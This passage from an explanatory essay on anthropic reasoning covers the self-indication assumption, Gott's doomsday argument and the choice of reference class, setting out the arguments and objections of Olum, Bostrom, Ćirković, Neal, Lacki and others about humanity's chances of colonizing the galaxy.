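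Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories were about equally likely beforehand, but suggests that they may not have been. Suppose a stranger asks you for a dollar and promises to return ten tomorrow. You refuse, and you would still refuse if he promised ten million. For that to make sense, your confidence in him must fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. Olum says we might likewise give a theory a lower prior the larger the universe it describes, which would cancel the philosopher's factor of a trillion.

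Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reply that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes. Scientists try to avoid needless assumptions, but they don't mind large amounts of matter. Bostrom and Ćirković also change the story so that both theories describe a universe of the same size, but one has a trillion times as many observers. A penalty on size now makes no difference, so the philosopher is as confident as before. He bets on the theory with more observers and loses. The experiment had only a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, but he still thinks his theory is a million times more likely, so he bets again.

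Olum could penalize theories for the number of observers instead of the size of the universe. Bostrom and Ćirković point out that this would cancel SIA and bring back the doomsday argument. This seems to be their strongest point. The lost bet is less persuasive, because they chose its outcome, and someone who accepts SIA would call that outcome a one-in-a-trillion event.

Other philosophers have disagreed about whether anything cancels SIA's effect when you don't know your birth rank. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, claims that the doomsday argument works without that knowledge, which would help defend SIA against Bostrom's objection. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, argues that Monton's argument fails.

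SIA may also conflict with what astronomers see. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out that SIA should lead us to expect a crowded universe, yet we have found no sign of anyone else. Supporters of SIA would then need some process that limits the number of observers.

### A compromise from 2026

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that avoids the Presumptuous Philosopher but keeps the doomsday argument. For a reasoner called Alice, they multiply the probability that a person with exactly her memories and circumstances exists by the probability of drawing her, given that she exists, from all observers.

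Suppose Alice knows that she is the 60 billionth human. Only one person in history could fit that description, so she is no more likely to exist under *colonize* than under *stay*. The chance of drawing her from N humans is 1/N, which makes *colonize* a billion times less likely. The philosopher, however, doesn't know his rank, so with M observers in the universe, there are M chances for someone exactly like him to exist and a 1/M chance of drawing him. These factors cancel, and the two theories remain equally likely.

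The statistician Radford Neal proposed a method in 2006 that uses only the probability that Alice exists. It gives even odds between *stay* and *colonize*, but it leads to conclusions like the Presumptuous Philosopher's. The doomsday result therefore depends entirely on the imaginary draw. Brewer and colleagues defend the draw by describing a professor who writes a program to analyze its user's memories but can't predict which of the N observers will use it. A critic could answer that nobody actually draws Alice, and that her being herself adds no evidence beyond the fact that she exists.

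Brewer and colleagues accept that their method can mislead people in unusual positions. If Alice knew she was the last human alive after a disaster, the same factor of 1/N would count against a large past population. They reply that she would have plenty of other evidence about the past, which could easily outweigh a "relatively modest" factor. The factor is modest when the totals differ by a factor of two or ten, but *colonize* has a billion times as many people as *stay*.

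## Who counts as an observer you might have been?

Gott's argument treats you as a random draw from a group of observers, which philosophers call the *reference class*, and its conclusion depends on who belongs to that group. If the class contains everyone who would live in a colonized galaxy, the fact that you live on Earth is strong evidence against colonization. If the class leaves those people out, or counts each civilization as a single member, that fact is only weak evidence about whether we will colonize anything.

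### Drawing people or drawing civilizations

Gott's comparison of intelligent species relies on drawing individuals at random. Suppose you draw a civilization instead. If one in ten colonizes its galaxy, then nine times out of ten you will pick one that does not, however many people the colonizers have. Someone who reasons this way would not find our position surprising, and could not infer from it that colonizers are rare.

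In *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*, Vilenkin, a cosmologist at Tufts University, wanted to predict the constants of nature in a theory with many universes. He proposed that we think of our civilization as picked at random from all civilizations, and called this the *principle of mediocrity*. In a note he allowed for giving more weight to civilizations with more individuals, since this didn't change his conclusions. Gott's argument depends on this weighting, because it makes civilizations that colonize their galaxies count for more. *The Principle of Mediocrity* (Vilenkin 2011) instead treats each of us as an individual observer picked at random, and cites Gott's paper for a similar idea.

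Vilenkin defends the principle with a bet. Someone puts a hat on your head that you can't see. Of the people around you, 80% wear white hats and 20% wear black. If everyone bets that their own hat is white, 80% of them win. This is a good reason to assume you are typical when you know the mix of hats but not the color of your own. Gott's problem is the reverse, because you know that you live on your home planet and want to know how many observers don't.

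Olum, a colleague of Vilenkin's at Tufts, argues in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* for counting individuals rather than civilizations. He points out that dwarf galaxies outnumber large ones, but we aren't surprised to live in a large one, because large galaxies have most of the stars. He admits that a civilization is a less arbitrary group than a galaxy, since its members discuss their observations with one another. To test whether this matters, he imagines that you get a letter inviting you to join an experiment. Thousands of people will be divided into groups, half with 10 members and half with 1,000.

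Before you arrive, you should be about 99% sure that you will be in a large group, because 1,000 of every 1,010 participants are. If you find yourself in a small one, you should suspect that you weren't chosen by chance, or that the letter misdescribed the experiment. Talking it over with the other nine people doesn't change this.

According to *Copernican Reasoning About Intelligent Extraterrestrials*, more than half of the world's countries have fewer than 5.8 million people, yet a randomly chosen person has a 95% chance of coming from a country larger than that. A student who didn't know which country she lived in should therefore guess a populous one. Sticking a pin in a list of countries is a different kind of draw because it selects a country, not a person. Pointing a telescope at the nearest inhabited planet likewise selects a civilization, so counting civilizations makes sense there.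 You are in the student's position, so if you are a random draw at all, Olum's way of counting seems better.

Drawing from groups instead of individuals can even reverse Gott's conclusion. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, asks why the unit shouldn't be an intellectual community, since people have worked on these arguments together. The past had many such communities, modern communications have left us with one, and a collapse of civilization would produce many again. A civilization that colonized the galaxy would probably stay in touch and remain a single community. Colonization would then mean fewer communities in total, which by Gott's reasoning makes colonization more likely. The colonists might not form one community, since messages would take tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy. But Neal doesn't believe the conclusion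 himself, and uses it to show that Gott needs a reason to rule such units out.

Pimbblet, in *Defining civilization utilizing anthropic reasoning*, adds that a civilization has no obvious boundary. You could draw one around a nation, a planet or a galaxy. He argues that we are typical in each case, provided we count only observers we have detected. But that condition guarantees the result, and it would stop us from learning anything about observers we haven't detected.

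### Olum's conflict

If individuals are the right unit to count, our position seems very unlikely. Olum starts from inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. Most versions imply an infinite universe, in which some civilizations must already have filled their galaxies. He counts only observers who are alive now.

1. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars. If 1% of them have a planet fit for colonists, that makes a billion planets.
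2. If each planet holds about as many people as the Earth, or 10^10 in round numbers, a galactic civilization has 10^19 members.
3. Suppose that only 10% of existing civilizations are this large and the other 90% have 10^10 members each. Olum thinks this understates the large ones, because a young civilization should soon either die out or spread, and those that spread should last much longer.
4. For every 10^19 people in a large civilization, there are then 9 × 10^10 in small ones. Only about one observer in 100 million lives in a small civilization, and you are one of them.

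The odds get worse if some civilizations go further. A civilization that spread as far as possible might fill ten million large galaxies, and one that captured most of each star's energy could support a billion times as many people there. Even if very few civilizations did either, they would contain most of the observers in the universe.

Gott and Olum use much the same arithmetic but draw different conclusions. Gott takes the fraction of civilizations that colonize as unknown and infers that it must be tiny. Olum can think of many things that might stop a civilization, such as nuclear war or a decision not to grow, but he finds it hard to believe that they stop all but one in a billion. He says that a theory whose predictions fail this badly must be rejected, and that either our picture of the universe or the reasoning is wrong.

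Bayes's theorem shows why living in a small civilization can't settle whether colonizers are rare or you are wrong to treat yourself as a random draw from all observers. Suppose you initially thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that colonizers are as rare as one in a billion. If they are that rare, about half of all observers live in small civilizations. If 10% of civilizations are large, only one observer in 100 million does. Finding yourself in a small civilization should therefore leave you favoring rarity by about 50,000 to one. But the same observation supports the hypothesis that the random draw is a mistake at least as strongly, because that hypothesis doesn't imply that you should have expected to live in a large civilization. Your preference between the two explanations depends on how plausible you found each beforehand.

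Olum is reluctant to give up such reasoning altogether. When he wrote, physicists had not yet discovered the Higgs particle, but experiments had apparently ruled out a mass of 75 GeV (GeV is a unit of particle mass). In an infinite universe, some unlucky civilizations would fail to detect the Higgs even if it had that mass. We can rule out that mass only by assuming that we are probably not one of them.

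### Can we explain our position?

Perhaps only small civilizations worry about this problem, because the distant ancestors of the large ones solved it. If so, you should compare yourself only with others who are asking the question. Olum replies that this restriction would also invalidate the Higgs argument. Civilizations that have found the particle no longer wonder what its mass is, so we would have to exclude them too, and we could then infer nothing from our failure to find it. He sees no reason to exclude one group but not the other.

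We might also be a lost colony, part of a large civilization without knowing it. Even if only 1% of the people in large civilizations lived in lost colonies, the chance of seeing what we see would rise from one in 100 million to one in 100, and we would almost certainly be in such a colony. But Olum sees no reason why a large civilization would divide itself like this, and he expects civilizations that stayed united to spread faster.

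Advanced civilizations might instead consist of very few individuals. A colonized galaxy with a single mind on each of its billion planets would have fewer observers than the Earth. But this idea works only if nearly every colonizing civilization changes in this way. If one colonizer in a million kept ordinary individuals, those few would still contain about 99% of all observers.

Olum's preferred explanation combines several obstacles. Perhaps 10% of civilizations survive nuclear weapons, 10% of those survive nanotechnology, 10% of those keep their individuality, and 10% of those choose to colonize. Nine such steps would reduce the fraction to one in a billion, though he still calls this "somewhat of a stretch". The obstacles must come after a civilization reaches our stage, because if life or intelligence rarely evolves, small and large civilizations both become rarer and the ratio between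 them stays the same. If this explanation is correct, most of the obstacles are still ahead of us, and Gott is right about our prospects.

### Is it too early for large civilizations?

Ćirković, in *Too Early?*, objects that Olum treats the universe as if it never changed. It may be that very few civilizations have become large so far. The early universe had fewer of the heavy elements that make up rocky planets, and more gamma-ray bursts, explosions that could destroy life across much of a galaxy. Ćirković models the chance that a small civilization has become large by time t as

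p(t) = p₀ (1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where p₀ is the chance it would eventually approach and τ measures how long the universe stays hostile. If τ is much longer than the time so far, p(t) is small, and few observers yet live in large civilizations.

The difficulty is that, with Olum's populations and p₀ at 10%, τ must be about 100 million times the present age of the galaxy for even half of all observers to live in small civilizations. If τ is only ten times the galaxy's age, your chance of being in a small civilization is still about one in ten million. Ćirković suggests that several slow steps could combine, and eight steps, each with a timescale that long, would be enough. But two of his examples, the evolution of complex life and of intelligence, happen before any civilization exists, so they would help only if they had delayed intelligence almost everywhere until very recently.

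His reply also does not refute Gott's argument. Olum counts only observers alive now, so his argument depends on whether the colonists have arrived yet. Gott gives equal weight to everyone who will ever live, including colonists who arrive in ten billion years. Ćirković himself expects the conflict to grow sharper as the universe ages.

### Could you have been a machine?

Gott asks people who expect machine or genetically engineered successors why they aren't one themselves. The question counts against their view only if they could have been one. Gott's definition of an intelligent observer, which requires abstract reasoning, would seem to include such machines. But in *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom points out that our descendants might be "posthumans" who belong to a different reference class. Your birth rank would then suggest only that our descendants will become posthuman before vastly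 more humans have lived. Posthumans could still fill the galaxy, and the fact that you aren't one would be no evidence against it.

Leslie thinks you may choose the class of observers to suit your question. If you want to know how many red balls an urn contains, you first decide whether pink counts as red, and the calculation works either way. Similarly, he thinks you can count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human, or leave them out if you care only about people like us. He also thought little depended on the choice, because the argument is already a warning about the next few centuries, and he expected few machines in that period that people would call human. Bostrom replied that many who had studied the matter expected machines with human-level thought before 2050.

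Bostrom's main objection is that different classes can give different answers to the same question. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will exist for exactly as long as humanity does. You think there is a 25% chance that both will be gone by 2100. Bostrom gives no totals, so take these:

| | Humans ever born | People who ever know about Crick and Watson | 
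|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 75 billion | 2 billion |
| Extinction later | 750 billion | 200 billion |
| Chance of extinction by 2100, using this class | 77% | 97% |

You can't believe both figures. Leslie answered a similar worry, about the class of people born in the same week as you or later, by saying that you should start with a very low prior for extinction in that week. His answer doesn't help here, because the prior is 25% in both columns.

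*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the use of several reference classes with an example that ranks people by the latitude of their birthplace. You could compare yourself with everyone in your country or everyone in your hemisphere, and learn something about the size of the group in either case. On this view, the classes that mislead are those we notice because we have only recently entered them, such as people who know about DNA. That doesn't settle whether to include your successors in the class. If everyone who colonizes the galaxy is a machine, including machines makes colonization a billion times less likely, while excluding them doesn't change the odds.

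Bostrom's solution is to divide observers into *observer-moments*, short stretches of a person's experience, and let the same person use different classes at different times. The choice of class is partly subjective, but the class can't include rocks, for example, or exclude everyone born before you. This lets you reject the doomsday argument but doesn't show that someone who accepts it is wrong, so two people with the same evidence could make estimates about colonization that differ by a factor of a billion.

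### Doing without a reference class

Neal finds this freedom to choose a class unacceptable. Bostrom compares it to choosing a prior, but Neal says a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while the choice of a class expresses at most an ethical judgment about who counts. Our descendants might colonize the galaxy only after they start putting computers in their brains, but whether we call them human can't affect whether they will get there.

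Neal's own method needs no reference class, because it uses only the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists. Under SSA, the probability of your evidence is D/C, where C is the number of observers in the reference class and D is the number who have your evidence. SIA multiplies this by C, which leaves D. Neal's method gives the same result without either assumption.

Olum illustrates the advantage with a variant of God's coin toss. Heads still gives ten humans, but on tails God adds 990 chimpanzees instead of 990 more people. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA alone, heads is 99% likely if you could have been a chimpanzee, and 50% likely if you couldn't. Olum thinks it is absurd that you would need to study chimpanzee minds when you already know you aren't a chimpanzee. With SIA the answer is 50% either way, but accepting SIA also means accepting the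 Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning.

Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, tries to avoid both problems. He begins with a teacher who says that we can't be at the exact center of history, since that would be a special place. About 109 billion people have been born, so the teacher is 95% confident that the number still to come is either below 98 billion or above 119 billion. It could be zero or many trillions. As a statement about a random draw, this is as valid as Gott's interval. Lacki concludes that the doomsday argument gets its force from the factor of 1/N, which penalizes any theory with many observers, and not from beginnings or ends being special.

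He then applies that factor to other people. Suppose you give one chance in a billion to solipsism, the idea that you are the only conscious being. You were certain to be you if solipsism is true, but the chance was only one in 100 billion if 100 billion people are conscious, so after updating you should be 99% sure that nobody else is. You could avoid this conclusion by starting with a much smaller prior. Lacki also describes a less arbitrary solution, which is to divide solipsism into separate hypotheses about which person is the conscious one. Each of the 100 billion hypotheses then gets a tiny share of the prior, and the effect disappears.

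Lacki treats humanity's future in a similar spirit, by asking what each theory predicts will physically happen. Somebody is the 60 billionth human whether we stay on Earth or colonize the galaxy, so that person's existence favors neither theory. An outsider who picked one human at random from all of history and got the 60 billionth would learn something, because the pick could have turned out differently, but you made no such pick. You can use facts about who you are only to choose which of several provisional calculations to rely on.

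This leaves the odds of colonization unchanged without relying on SIA's preference for large populations, but it departs from ordinary updating. If you didn't know your birth rank and thought the two futures equally likely, learning that your rank was in the trillions would prove that humanity had a large future. By the usual rules, learning that it was 60 billion must then count at least somewhat against a large future, but on Lacki's view it doesn't.

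Brewer and colleagues (2026) keep the reference class and argue that it does no harm if it is at least as large as the group you are asking about. To learn whether our successors will fill the galaxy, you would therefore have to include them in the class, as Gott does. You wouldn't have to decide whether they are conscious. Brewer and colleagues say we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether language models, dogs or ants are conscious.

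They also argue that enlarging the class further makes no substantive difference. Being born in Wales is evidence that the Welsh are a large share of the British. If you widen the class to the whole world, the Welsh share of humanity is the British share of humanity multiplied by the Welsh share of the British. Your birth in Wales is still evidence that both of those shares are large.

This works for humanity's share of all observers, but Gott's question is about the total number of humans. Suppose there are 10^24 aliens whatever we do, and that there will be 10^20 humans if we colonize the galaxy and 10^11 if we don't. If only humans count as observers you might have been, your birth rank lowers the odds of colonization by a factor of a billion. If aliens count too, it lowers them by about one part in 10,000. Brewer and colleagues can keep the larger effect only by assuming that humanity's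 share of all observers would be no larger if there were more humans, which would require more aliens to exist if we colonize the galaxy than if we don't.
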